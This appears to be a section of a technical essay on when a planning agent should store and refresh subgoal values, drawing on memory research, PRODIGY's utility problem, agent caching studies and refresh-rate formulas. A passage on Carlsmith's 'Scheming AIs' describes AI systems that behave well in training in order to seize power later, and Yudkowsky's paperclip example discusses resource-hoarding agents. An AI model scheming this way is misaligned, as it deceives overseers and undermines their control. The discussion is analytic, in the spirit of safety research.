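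*Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* (Stevens, Marewski and colleagues, 2016) describes how the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler tested this idea with headlines in *The New York Times*. They counted how often a word had appeared in the previous 100 days and checked whether it appeared on day 101. The probability that it did rose in a straight line with the number of past appearances. It fell with the time since the last one, quickly at first and then more slowly. Computer caches rely on a similar pattern. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) notes that content a program has just requested is likely to be requested again.

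A standard model of human memory, ACT-R, combines frequency and recency in one formula for the odds that a person will need an item:

p / (1 − p) = t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₘ^(−d)

Here p is the need probability, each t is the time since one past use, m is the number of past uses, and d sets how fast old uses lose weight. With d = 0.5, an item used 1, 4 and 16 days ago has odds of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, or a need probability of 64%. An item used 16, 25 and 100 days ago has odds of 0.55, or 35%, despite the same number of uses. Measuring time in hours instead of days would change both percentages but not their order. An agent can therefore use the formula to rank items, but has to fit it to data before using it to estimate n.

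Stevens and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 years of records of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. If two chimpanzees had met on k of the past 15 days, the probability that they would meet the next day was about 0.14 + 0.05k. A pair that had not met at all still had a 14% chance, and a pair that had met every day had an 89% chance. An agent that estimated the probability as k/15 would have predicted 0% and 100%. But in large flocks of birds, past contact may not predict future contact at all.

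The chance that a subgoal recurs also depends on the present situation. Stocco, Rice and colleagues explain in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (2023) that the odds of needing a memory are its odds from past use multiplied by how well it fits the present context. The courier robot faces a charging decision on 40% of mornings, so the odds are 2 to 3. If snow is three times as likely on those mornings as on the others, the odds on a snowy morning rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

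The number of uses over the whole horizon, n, can't be found by multiplying tomorrow's need probability by the number of days if demand is fading, because the result will be too high. Suppose the robot has a 40% chance of needing a value for a temporary building site tomorrow, and the chance on day t is 40% divided by √t. Over 100 days it can expect about 7 uses instead of 40, which is barely enough to justify the set-up.

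Past counts can also mislead when the tasks change. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of geometric patterns and let them save any part for reuse. For half the participants, each group of four patterns shared a hidden part. The researchers compared the parts people saved with those chosen by an algorithm that multiplied each part's size by how often it had appeared so far. This score is recurrence times the work saved, with no stale loss. The parts people saved shortened the full series of solutions more than the algorithm's did, which suggests people were anticipating later patterns. However, the comparison used the parts participants saved most often as a group, so it does not show that each person was good at anticipating later patterns. The researchers also did not build a model that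 predicts future tasks in the way they think people do.

### Starting from a prior

A new agent has no past uses to count, but it may have a prior, an estimate it holds before it has experience of its own. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes taking this prior from a model that predicts sequences of words or actions. A trie is a branching tree whose paths spell out sequences. Each branch carries the model's probability for the next step, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole sequence. If the robot has a 40% chance of charging first and then a 50% chance of updating its map next, that sequence has a probability of 20%. The agent can store the results for the most probable sequences before anyone asks for them.

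If the prior is exactly right, no other set of the same size will be reused more often than the one it selects, so an agent that learns from counts can at best catch up. Magarshak also calculates how long the advantage lasts, but the proof applies a standard inequality in the wrong direction, so that figure is unreliable. Whether the prior is right matters more, but the analysis assumes that it is, and that requests arrive independently from a fixed distribution. As Magarshak acknowledges, real requests come in bursts and shift over time.

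An agent can reduce its dependence on the prior by combining it with counts. In simplified notation, Magarshak's estimate of how often an item will be reused is

(observed uses + w × prior probability) / (observed requests + w)

where w is the number of requests the prior is worth. Suppose the prior probability is 2%, w is 100, and the true rate is 10%. The estimate starts at 2%, reaches 6% after 100 requests with 10 uses, and reaches 9.2% after 900 requests with 90 uses. A larger w protects the agent from reading too much into a few early requests, but it also makes a bad prior last longer.

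Magarshak calculates the break-even point for storing 1,000 answers in advance out of a million possible inputs. Demand follows a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common input is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The 1,000 most common inputs then account for about half of all requests, so storing their answers breaks even after roughly 1,900 requests, when the average stored answer has saved one computation. By then, the most common answer would have been used about 130 times, while the thousandth would have only a 13% chance of having been used at all. Only about the top 130 answers would each be expected to save at least as much computation as they took to produce, so an agent that expects only about 1,900 requests should store far fewer than 1,000.

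### Hit rates in a working system

In *AgenticCache*, Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) measured recurrence in agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments. A language model normally chooses each step of such an agent's plan. AgenticCache instead records which steps have followed which, along with conditions such as how many objects the agent was holding. After "go grasp target", for instance, the next step was "put into container" 59.7% of the time. A hit occurs when the cache holds a next step whose recorded conditions fit the current situation.

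The hit rate was at least 73% on household transport tasks and over 66% on a puzzle game, but only 39–46% on cooking. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the greater variety of cooking plans. More varied plans spread the same number of decisions over more situations, so each stored step comes up less often and more situations have no match.

A hit means only that the cache supplied a step, and that step may be wrong. In a test on another transport task, agents with a fixed cache succeeded 24% of the time. They succeeded 70.7% of the time when a language model running in the background updated the cache and replaced wrong steps.

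The highest hit rate did not bring the largest saving either. With GPT-5 as the language model, AgenticCache cut total running time from 12.86 hours to 1.75 on cooking, but only from 3.36 to 1.55 on household transport. One likely reason is that each miss took 9 to 29 seconds to resolve in the cooking and puzzle environments, compared with 5 to 7 in household transport. This suggests that each hit also saved more time in cooking and puzzles. Hits don't account for all of the saving, because some of it came from letting the agent act while the language model worked.

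For these tests, Kim and colleagues first filled the cache with steps from one to four training episodes per environment, as a prior. Agents that started with an empty cache still finished standard transport tasks 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as agents without a cache. Filling the cache in advance mainly helped with the first few decisions, as one would expect if agents quickly gather their own counts. All these tasks were fairly structured, however, and Kim and colleagues expect less repetition in open-ended work such as free exploration, which they did not test.

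## Estimating the computation each reuse saves

Kim and colleagues' agents saved the most time on cooking, where they found a usable step least often. The savings therefore depend on both how often a subgoal recurs and c − h, the computation used for planning minus the computation used for lookup.

### Planning the agent would have done anyway

The courier robot's half hour of planning gave c = 100. Suppose 18 of those 30 minutes go to planning a delivery route, which the robot needs whatever it decides about charging. The stored value then replaces only 12 minutes of planning, so c is 40. After subtracting 2 for the lookup and 20 for the stale loss, the net saving per reuse falls from 78 to 18, and storing the value becomes worthwhile at the 28th reuse instead of the seventh.

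The saving c also can't exceed the computation the agent would actually have used. If the robot always stops planning after half an hour, c is at most 100, even if a complete plan would take a week. If the stored value also leads to better decisions than the half-hour plan, that gain belongs in qL, not c.

The saving also depends on what else the agent has stored, because stored items can overlap. *Information Filtering* (Markovitch and Scott, 1993) defines the utility of a piece of knowledge as the difference it makes to an agent's expected performance. Under this definition, utility depends on the problems the agent will face, how it solves them and what else it knows, so an item that helps one agent can slow another down.

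The computation that lookups take is easy to underestimate, because it includes searches that find nothing. Suppose the robot searches its store before every decision and finds a value that applies one time in ten. If each search takes 2 units of computation, the robot uses 20 units for each value it finds, so h is 20. The robot avoids this by looking up the battery value only when it has to decide about charging.

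### Cutting a search tree short

In a search tree, a stored value saves more the closer it is to the start of the plan. Let b be the branching factor, which is the number of options at each step, and d the depth, which is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A full search examines b + b² + … + b^d states. If the planner finds a stored value for a state at depth k, it can skip everything below that state, which amounts to

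b + b² + … + b^(d−k) states

The planner still has to search down to depth k. If every state at that depth has a stored value, the planner makes b^k lookups, and

net saving = b^k × (b + b² + … + b^(d−k) − h)

where h is the cost of one lookup, measured in the number of states the planner could have examined instead.

The courier robot's week has eight options a day for seven days, so a full search examines 2,396,744 states. If a lookup takes as long as examining ten states, the savings are:

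| Stored values cover the end of | States each lookup removes | Lookups | Net saving, as a share of the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 299,592 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Day 3 | 4,680 | 512 | 99.8% |
| Day 5 | 72 | 32,768 | 84.8% |
| Day 6 | 8 | 262,144 | −21.9% |

On day 6, each lookup takes as much computation as searching ten states but removes only eight from the search, so the stored values make the search slower. A nearly empty store can also slow the search. Suppose only one of the 512 states at the end of day 3 has a stored value, and the planner checks all 512 to find it. The lookups take as much computation as searching 5,120 states, and the value removes only 4,680.

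The large savings in the table assume a planner that explores every branch separately. A planner that works backwards through the robot's four basic states needs only 224 calculations for the week. Storing the values for the end of day 3 saves that planner four days of work, or 128 calculations, but the four lookups take 40, so the net saving is 88 calculations instead of about 2.4 million. An engineer who estimates c from the size of the tree will greatly overestimate it if the agent would otherwise have worked backwards.

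### PRODIGY's test for learned rules

In the 1980s, researchers building problem solvers that learned from their own searches ran into the problem that lookups take computation. Steven Minton studied learned planning rules using one of these solvers, a general-purpose planner called PRODIGY. After working on a problem, PRODIGY analysed why a choice had succeeded or failed and stored the result as a control rule to guide later searches. Chaudhry and Holder's *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning* gives an example from a world of toy blocks. If the planner has to put block X on block Y and block Y on block Z, it should put Y on Z first, because otherwise it will have to undo its own work. This rule records which subgoal to pursue first rather than a numerical value for each, but it saves planning in the same way.

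Such rules did not always make the planner faster. As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, put it, the total benefit of applying the knowledge has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. In 1988, Minton turned this into a measure for each rule:

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × probability that it applies when tested) − average cost of testing it

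Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies and takes 8 milliseconds to test. If it applies in one test out of 20, it gains an average of 10 − 8 = 2 milliseconds per test. If it applies in one out of 40, it loses an average of 3.

The probability in Minton's formula is the chance that a rule applies on a given test, so it differs from n, the expected number of reuses. Dividing the formula by that probability gives the saving per reuse. In the first case, each successful use requires 20 tests on average, so h is 160 milliseconds and c − h is 40 milliseconds. The formula has no term for stale loss because PRODIGY derived its rules from a complete and correct description of each small world it worked in.

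PRODIGY applied the measure in two stages. It first compared the time needed to test a new rule with the time the rule would have saved on the problem it came from, and dropped the rule if the saving was smaller. It then monitored the remaining rules on later problems and discarded any whose total testing time exceeded the total time they saved.

Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's book of the same name, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. This was close to its speed with handwritten rules.

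A rule that removes options at every step should help more as problems get longer. For example, cutting four options to three reduces a five-step search from 1,024 end states to 243, about a fourfold saving, and a ten-step search from 1,048,576 to 59,049, almost eighteenfold. Zito-Wolf also points out that PRODIGY's results did not clearly show this growth, so it is hard to tell from them how much the rules would have saved on larger problems.

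### When the rule library grows too large

The "utility problem" occurs when knowledge that a system learned in order to work faster makes it slower. Francis and Ram's *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* analyses the most common form, in which searching a growing library comes to take more computation than the library saves. A planner like PRODIGY tests its rules at every state it visits, so each rule it adds increases the computation spent on testing. The 
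savings are limited, however, because even perfect rules can only lead the planner straight to the goal.

Suppose a search without rules visits 1,000 states, and perfect rules reduce that to the ten on the path to the goal. The rules then save 990 visits. If testing a rule takes a tenth as long as visiting a state, and the planner tests every rule at each of the ten states, each rule adds the equivalent of one visit per problem. With more than 990 rules, the planner is slower than it would be with none.

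Francis and Ram compare this with case-based reasoning, in which a system retrieves one past solution at the start of a problem and then adapts it. If adapting the solution also takes ten steps, the system can search a library of up to 9,900 solutions before it loses time, because it searches only once. The same applies to stored values. A courier robot can use a much slower lookup without losing time if it looks up the value of a full battery once each morning rather than at every junction.

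Holder and Chaudhry, in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, measured this effect on several small sets of problems. As their system learned from more training problems, the work it needed to solve new ones generally fell, reaching its lowest point after fewer than five training problems, and then rose. In a related experiment, Chaudhry and Holder gave the system a domain in which only one rule fitted each goal. Learned preferences between rules couldn't save any planning there, so they made the system slower from the start.

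Making rules quick to test does not always solve the problem. *An Asymptotic Analysis of Speedup Learning* considers planners that store useful sequences of actions and add them to their list of options, which can increase the branching factor. If the courier robot has nine options a day instead of eight, the number of possible week-long plans rises from about 2.1 million to 4.8 million. The analysis finds that even if this extra search arises on only a tiny fraction of problems, it can outweigh the savings on all the others.

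Later researchers improved both the estimates and the lookups. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found that PRODIGY's method estimated a rule's saving from a single example and ignored interactions between rules. If two rules each remove the same branch of a search, adding their separate savings counts that branch twice. They also found that the method could produce planners up to ten times slower than the original.

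Their system, COMPOSER, tested candidate rules without applying them. While the planner searched as usual, COMPOSER recorded which parts of the search each rule would have skipped, and subtracted the time spent testing the rule from the time it would have saved. It adopted a rule only when the results over several problems showed a benefit at a set confidence level, 90% in the experiments. It then discarded its statistics on the other candidates, since the new rule might have changed how much they would save. After 100 training problems, COMPOSER's planners were faster than those of four competing methods in all three test domains, including one where it adopted no rules.

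The courier robot could use the same method. It would keep planning every morning and record how much planning the stored 6 would have replaced. During the trial, it would do both the planning and the lookups, so the trial adds to the computation needed for set-up.

An agent can also predict savings from the structure of the problem. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding non-recursive explanations, which do not explain a goal through another goal of the same kind. Etzioni's program STATIC used this theory and matched PRODIGY in all of Minton's test domains. But when Gratch and DeJong selected PRODIGY's rules only for being non-recursive, they got the worst results of any method they tested. Although the best rules were non-recursive, many harmful ones were too.

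In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom divide the utility problem into the computation added by having many rules and the computation spent testing individual slow rules. They say earlier work had largely dealt with the first. Systems could test a condition shared by several rules just once, which had let them learn over a million rules while computation grew more slowly than the number of rules.

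The second demand on computation depends on how the system stores what it has learned. In an experiment on finding paths through a grid, Kim and Rosenbloom measured an average of 0.46 seconds per problem without learning. When the system flattened each solution into one long list of conditions, the time rose to 1.42 seconds, because testing the list meant trying huge numbers of combinations. When the rules preserved the structure of the original solution, the time fell to 0.34 seconds. Kim and Rosenbloom then designed a learning method and proved that using one of its rules never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. The term c − h in the payoff equation therefore cannot be negative when a rule applies, although the agent still spends computation testing rules that turn out not to apply.

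Markovitch and Scott's program, LASSY, stored results it had proved so that it could reuse them in later proofs. These results were all correct, but they could greatly lengthen attempts to prove something false, since the program had more routes to try before giving up. LASSY therefore did not use its stored results when an attempt was likely to fail.

### How much work one link in a plan takes

Even if lookups take little computation, c may be small for goals such as resources. Yudkowsky's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* responds to the claim that agents wanting resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than agents wanting them as a means. Its example is an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent needs matter, so it has to explore space, build probes, gather materials and, many steps later, lay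 rails for a cart of titanium. At each step, it has to avoid spoiling later steps.

Yudkowsky argues that any competent agent constantly works out which steps lead to its goals, since it could not otherwise build a factory or even cross a room without tangling its limbs. Adding one more link, from resources to paperclips, takes little extra computation. Most of the computation goes into planning how to build probes and factories, which an agent that only hoards resources would also have to do. Checking every plan against a complicated final goal might take 5% more computation, but Yudkowsky thinks the agent should accept this, because an agent that hoards resources for their own sake won't give them up later to serve the final goal.

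If the stored value saves the courier robot only 5% of its planning, c is 5. Looking up the value uses 2, so each reuse saves a net 3. Storing the value could then be worthwhile only if the chance of a harmful flip were below 0.75%, compared with 24.5% before. Even with no harmful flips, the robot would need 167 reuses to make up for the computation used in set-up.

However, this calculation covers only the work of confirming that resources still serve the final goal. An agent often also needs to know how much they are worth. The courier robot can see at once that a charged battery helps it deliver parcels, but to decide whether a charge is worth making two parcels late, it has to work out what it would do with the charge. Similarly, deciding how much leisure to give up for another £1,000 means thinking through what the money could buy. In the search tree, this work is all the search below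 depth k, which can be most of the plan.

Yudkowsky observes that the best chess programs have no separate parts that each pursue their own goal, such as protecting the queen whatever the consequences. But chess programs can't search to the end of most games, so they look a certain distance ahead and then estimate how good the position is. In many programs, that estimate includes a fixed value for each piece. Such a program uses these stored values only where the search stops, so it can still sacrifice its queen when the search finds a win.

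Yudkowsky's own planner also takes shortcuts. It does not repeatedly work out what the titanium is for while it lays rails, because that rarely affects how to lay them. The argument therefore allows an agent to keep a subgoal without constantly working out its purpose, but it counts against keeping the subgoal after a check that takes little computation would have shown that it no longer helps.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* roughly estimates how much computation it takes to reason from ends to means. The report concerns AI systems that might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would first have to work out that behaving well serves its goal. Carlsmith imagines a neural network that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses at least ten of them for this reasoning, or about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith calls the calculation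 hazy. A network that could do this reasoning in parallel with its other work might lose fewer steps to it, and one with memory might not have to repeat it for every input.

If the stored value saved the robot only 0.1% of its planning, each use would save 0.1 units of computation but the lookup would take 2, so storing the value would never be worthwhile. But a value built into a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may need almost no lookup. A saving of 0.1% could then add up over billions of uses, if anything in training rewards the network for saving computation. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion might take up space in the weights too. Some reasoning is also harder to store. The conclusion that good behaviour benefits the system may hold for a long time, but the system would have to check repeatedly whether it had an opportunity to seize power.

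Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith describes a case where the saving is much larger. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although those rules might fail in another market, such as cryptocurrency. The rules replace nearly all the trader's calculation, so c is large. Carlsmith expects that pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations will favour such rules, while pressure to adapt to many different situations will favour explicit reasoning.

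Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an agent that makes a full plan for every decision and can easily tell when resources have stopped being useful. Storing the value of resources saves this agent only one link. It saves much more for an agent that can look only a few steps ahead, has to weigh resources against other things, or would not otherwise plan at all. People, chess programs and the courier robot all fit at least one of these descriptions some of the time. A more capable planner might fit them less often, but any planner that can't search to the end needs a substitute for the rest of the search.

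### Measurements from language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 measured savings and overheads in language-model agents that reused or skipped intermediate work, such as the steps of a plan or passages of written reasoning. The results help with counting c and h, but they do not show how much computation an agent would save by storing the worth of resources, because these agents did not store the values of goals.

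Heng (2026) observes in *LazyAgent* that many agent systems run every step of a plan as soon as its inputs are ready, whether or not the current request needs it. LazyAgent runs only the steps the request needs. On 154 workflows from real use, it reduced processor time by 42.0% compared with a system that ran every available step until it had met the request. The main saving came from skipping unnecessary steps, not from reusing stored results.

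Heng also calculates what would happen if an agent decided about each step separately:

net saving = cost of the steps it skips − cost of checking every step

One workflow combines telescope images in 58 jobs, but a request for a single image needs only 19 of them. If each job takes 10 units of computation, skipping the other 39 saves 390 units. If checking whether a job is needed takes 1 unit, the 58 checks leave a net saving of 332. If the agent instead asks a language model about each job, at 7 units per check, the checks take 406 units, 16 more than skipping the jobs saves. LazyAgent avoids this by tracing the plan back from the request to find all the necessary steps together, without calling a language model. On workflows of this kind, LazyAgent added at most 0.43% overhead.

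Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, studied whether agents should keep their earlier reasoning. A language-model agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step. If old reasoning stays in the transcript, the model has to take it into account for every new token it processes. Deleting it also creates work, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first change in the text and has to reprocess everything after it.

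Whether keeping reasoning in the history takes less computation than removing it depends on how much text follows the reasoning and how much work is still to come. Wisznia and colleagues considered a 2,000-token passage of reasoning for one model with 20,000 tokens of history. If a seven-token answer follows the passage, keeping it takes less computation only for about the next 500 tokens of work. If a 4,000-token command follows, keeping it takes less computation for about the next 290,000 tokens. Storing text in this way therefore takes computation continually, not just when the agent uses the text, and h has to include that computation.

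The server's settings can reverse the result. Wisznia and colleagues took recorded runs of an agent on simulated science tasks and recalculated their cost under different settings. Deleting earlier reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server could reuse its computation on text the model had written, but only 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing. An estimate of c − h from one system may therefore have the wrong sign for another, even if both run the same model on the same tasks.

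Replaying recorded runs isolates the change in computation, but an agent may act differently when it sees different text. Wisznia and colleagues therefore ran agents again from the same points. On questions that required combining several facts, deleting earlier reasoning reduced the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points across four models. On the science tasks, it raised one model's successes from 3 to 20 out of 88. In a separate test, agents that carried their history from one science task to the next used 60% as much computation as agents that started afresh, but solved 17 of 96 new tasks rather than 30.

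## Estimating the cost of acting on a stale value

The agents that carried their history from one science task to the next saved computation but solved fewer tasks. The stale loss, qL, in the payoff equation covers such losses. An agent can lower q by recalculating its stored values from time to time, so estimating the stale loss includes working out how often to recalculate.

### Why stored values go stale

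A stored value can become inaccurate because the world changed, the present task differs from the ones the value came from, or the final goal changed. If the city installs a fast charger halfway along the courier robot's route, the world has changed and a full battery in the morning is worth less. On the quiet morning with five nearby parcels, the task is different even though the streets haven't changed. If the operator decides that parcels only have to arrive by the end of the day, the final goal has changed and the robot can charge at any time.

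All three problems occur in working systems. In Kim and colleagues' simulated tests of stored plans, a "go grasp" step could fail because another agent had already picked up the object. *MeCo* (2026) describes a system that lets teams of robots reuse plans from similar earlier tasks. A plan for packing groceries puts objects into a box, and using it for a task that is only similar adds unnecessary steps and can make planning fail. In *LatentRemedy* (2026), language-model agents with conflicting goals reused each other's stored computation in a bargaining game, and their reasoning often mixed up the two agents' tasks. When the researchers repeated the task instructions after the reused material, the mixing disappeared and the score in one version of the game reached 99.09%.

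The courier robot can detect a different task by reading the parcel list, and an old map by checking its date. Neither check detects a changed goal, which can make every value that served the old goal stale at once. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a test borrowed from experiments on animal habits. The paper's system takes procedures that a language model repeatedly works out from scratch and turns them into fixed scripts. From time to time, the system would simulate a case in which a script's objective has lost its value, and check whether the script stops. If it continues, its subgoal is in effect being treated as an end in itself.

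### Errors that change the decision

A stale value does harm only when it changes the decision, so the size of the error alone doesn't determine the loss. Measured in hundredths of a late parcel, the robot's stored battery value is 600 and the usual loss from charging is 200, so an error of 50 does no harm. But if the stored value were 201 and the true value 199, an error of 2 would make the robot charge when it shouldn't, and it would lose 1 because it would give up 200 to gain 199.

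When only one number is wrong, the loss can't exceed the error. If the agent compares two stored values, their errors can add up, so the loss can be as much as twice the larger error. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, with no loss where the gap between actions is large enough. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) shows that an error can change the choice only where the gap is at most twice the error. If each value is off by at most 50, a choice between actions whose values differ by 101 is safe. The robot's average loss of 400 therefore requires large errors. For example, if a charge gains nothing today and makes four parcels late, the robot compares the stored gain of 600 with the lateness penalty of 400, charges, and loses 400.

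*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent is more likely to choose the wrong action when two actions are close in value, but it also loses less by doing so. Most of the loss comes from choices where the gap between the actions' values is about as large as the error in the estimates.

This makes the loss shrink faster than the error. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the error always favors the worse action. An error of 200 flips 20% of decisions at an average loss of 100, or 20 per use. An error of 20 flips 2% at an average loss of 10, or 0.2 per use, so a tenfold reduction in the error reduces the loss a hundredfold. Kolomeytsev proves a general version, in which the loss shrinks faster when near-ties are rarer. An agent should therefore estimate q by counting how many decisions its wrong stored values change,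 because counting the wrong values themselves gives too high a figure.

Fresh planning can also be wrong, so a stored value doesn't have to be right as often as it would if planning were perfect. *Many Steps into One* gives the break-even reliability as the planner's own reliability minus the saving per use divided by L. If the robot's planning leads to the right action 95% of the time, a stored value is worth using as long as it does so more than 0.95 − 98/400 = 70.5% of the time.

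### How often to refresh

Suppose the agent uses a stored value r times per unit of time, and changes that make the value harmful happen u times per unit of time. The agent replans every T units of time and uses the stored result in between. If each replanning takes c units of computation, planning takes c/T units of computation per unit of time.

The expected number of changes in one interval is uT. A change is equally likely to come at any point, so on average it comes halfway through and leaves T/2 until the next refresh. In that time, the agent uses the value rT/2 times and loses L each time. The average loss per interval is uT × rT/2 × L, and dividing by T gives the loss per unit of time. The total is

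cost rate = c/T + ruLT/2

Longer intervals save planning but let the agent act on stale values for longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal:

best T = √(2c/(ruL))

The cost rate is then √(2cruL). Planning every time costs rc, so storing the value is better when √(2cruL) is less than rc, which simplifies to

r/u > 2L/c

Here r/u is the number of uses per change. With c = 100 and L = 400, the threshold is eight uses per change. If the robot gets 200 uses per change, it should refresh the value every ten uses. Planning then averages 10 per use and the loss from stale decisions averages another 10, for a total of 20 instead of 100.

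| Uses per change | Best time to refresh | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | every 2 uses | 100 |
| 32 | every 4 uses | 50 |
| 200 | every 10 uses | 20 |
| 800 | every 20 uses | 10 |
| 5,000 | every 50 uses | 4 |

The refresh interval doesn't have to be exact. At 200 uses per change, refreshing either every 5 uses or every 20 uses raises the cost only from 20 to 25. The robot could therefore misjudge u by a factor of four and still do nearly as well.

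The rule assumes that lookups are free, that changes are rare within an interval, and that each change does harm on every use until the next refresh. Adding 2 for lookups would raise the total from 20 to 22. The assumption that changes are rare is weakest near the threshold, where about one interval in four contains a change. If the robot refreshes exactly when it needs the value, that use can't be stale, and the threshold falls to about L/c, or four uses per change. Many changes do no lasting harm, because they never alter a decision or are later reversed, as when a closed road reopens. If only one change in ten is harmful, 200 uses per change amount to 2,000 uses per harmful change.

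In *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010), Ling and Mi derive the same square-root rule for stored copies of web pages. They assume that updates arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that the cost of each missed update grows in proportion to its age. They also prove that refreshing at random intervals is never better than refreshing at the best fixed interval.

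*Inattentive Consumers* (Reis, 2004) applies similar reasoning in economics to people who find it costly to revise their spending plans. For short intervals, the best time between revisions is roughly proportional to the square root of the planning cost. Cutting that cost to a hundredth therefore shortens the interval only to about a tenth, so even people with low planning costs may keep the same plan for a long time.

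### Changes that go unnoticed

An agent that sees changes only when it refreshes will underestimate u. If the robot's map has changed three times since the last refresh, the robot finds one difference. Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, explain that more observations don't remove this bias. They use a correction, which for N refreshes of which X found a change is

changes per interval = −ln[(N − X + 0.5)/(N + 0.5)]

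If 63 of 100 refreshes find a change, the simple estimate is 0.63 changes per interval and the corrected one is 0.99. Grimes and O'Brien fetched a sample of fast-changing web pages every hour. Fewer than 5% had changed every time, but the corrected estimate was that up to 25% changed at least once an hour on average. The correction assumes that changes come at random, but many pages changed exactly every 24 hours. For those, it is better to refresh just after the expected change.

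An agent can notice some changes without a refresh. Reis assumes that people notice at once when they lose a job or win the lottery, so they need scheduled revisions only for less conspicuous news. But an agent that relies on announcements does badly when some changes go unannounced. *Many Steps into One* tested stored solutions to questions about a set of facts that the researchers kept editing. A system that discarded a solution whenever someone announced a relevant edit gave 125 stale answers per 10,000 queries when 80% of edits were announced, 325 when half were, and 810 when none were. Adding a detector that watched for wrong answers cut these counts to 13, 28 and 66.

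Such detectors are slow when a value is only partly stale. Suppose a stored solution used to fail 5% of the time and now fails 25% of the time. A counter that adds a point for each success and subtracts one for each failure still goes up, because successes outnumber failures three to one. *Many Steps into One* calculates that each failure should count about seven times as much as a success. With those weights, a detector that may raise a false alarm about once in 160,000 uses needs 41 uses to catch the change. A counter that weights successes and failures equally takes 5.7 times as long. A detector also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, but when the courier robot charges unnecessarily, it doesn't see how the morning would have gone without charging.

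Weber and Taneja found a similar problem with their scripts. The guard that checks whether a request suits a script wrongly let through 2.6% of naturally reworded requests and 26% of requests close to the boundary. Checking the script's steps could not have caught 11 of 13 such failures, because the script took the right steps with the wrong details.

Even an agent that has received new information may keep using the old. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When a system stored every version and searched by similarity, it put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Ranking the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but left the old one in the list, where it can still mislead a language model. When the statements showed no dates, two methods that returned the same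 statement first for every question differed in accuracy by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with another, because one method also returned outdated versions.

Noticing that one change makes another stored item wrong is harder still. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise outdated memories and act on the new situation, using 400 everyday scenarios. The best model got 55.2% right. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions.

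### Rare, very large losses

Rare disasters also affect the refresh rule because it uses the average loss, and a short trial can easily miss them. Suppose the robot loses 100 on 99 of every 100 harmful flips and 30,100 on the other, for an average of 400. After 50 harmful flips, the robot has a 60% chance of having seen only the small losses. If so, it sets L at 100 and refreshes every 20 uses instead of every ten, which raises its true cost only from 20 to 25 per use.

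But suppose the rare loss is 2,000,000, perhaps because the robot fails to deliver urgent medicine. The true average loss is then about 20,100, and storing would be worthwhile only with more than 402 uses per change. The robot has 200. If it has seen only small losses, it still refreshes every 20 uses and expects an average cost of 10 per use. The actual average is about 1,010, ten times the cost of planning every time.

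If losses have no limit, there may be no best refresh interval. Reis gives the example of a consumer whose income could fall without limit in an instant. Any period of inattention would be too dangerous, but constant planning would be infinitely expensive. Reis suggests assuming that income can't fall that far that fast. An agent that uses the refresh rule similarly assumes that its losses are limited, and should have a reason for that assumption.

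Large losses may also cluster in particular situations. *Age of Information Minimization in Goal-Oriented Communication* (2025) notes that stale information about a monitored system usually does far more harm when the system is behaving abnormally. A single average loss would be too high for normal conditions and too low for abnormal ones. Suppose the robot's loss from using a stale map is 100 on a normal day and 2,500 in a flood, and the map changes once every 200 uses on average in both cases. The robot should refresh the map every 20 uses normally and every four in a flood. It could also decide case by case, by estimating the value of perfect information at that moment.

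### Errors that arrive together

When many tasks use the same stored value, a single change can make all of them go wrong. For example, a depot might have 100 courier robots that refresh their stored values every ten mornings, so that each robot acts on a stale value about 2.5% of the time. If each robot has its own value and these go stale independently, two or three robots are wrong on a typical morning, and more than ten are wrong less than once in 10,000 mornings. If all 100 share one value, they are all wrong on one morning in 40 and usually none are wrong otherwise. The average loss is 1,000 a morning in both cases, but with the shared value it comes as 40,000 in one morning. If the depot would lose a contract after such a morning, the average understates the damage.

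Sharing a value also spreads the planning needed for each refresh over many more uses. One round of planning serves the whole depot, which uses the value 20,000 times per change instead of 200. Under the rule, the value should then be refreshed every 100 uses, or every morning, and the cost falls from 20 per use to 2. So a widely shared value can be worth storing, provided somebody refreshes it as often as its wide use justifies.

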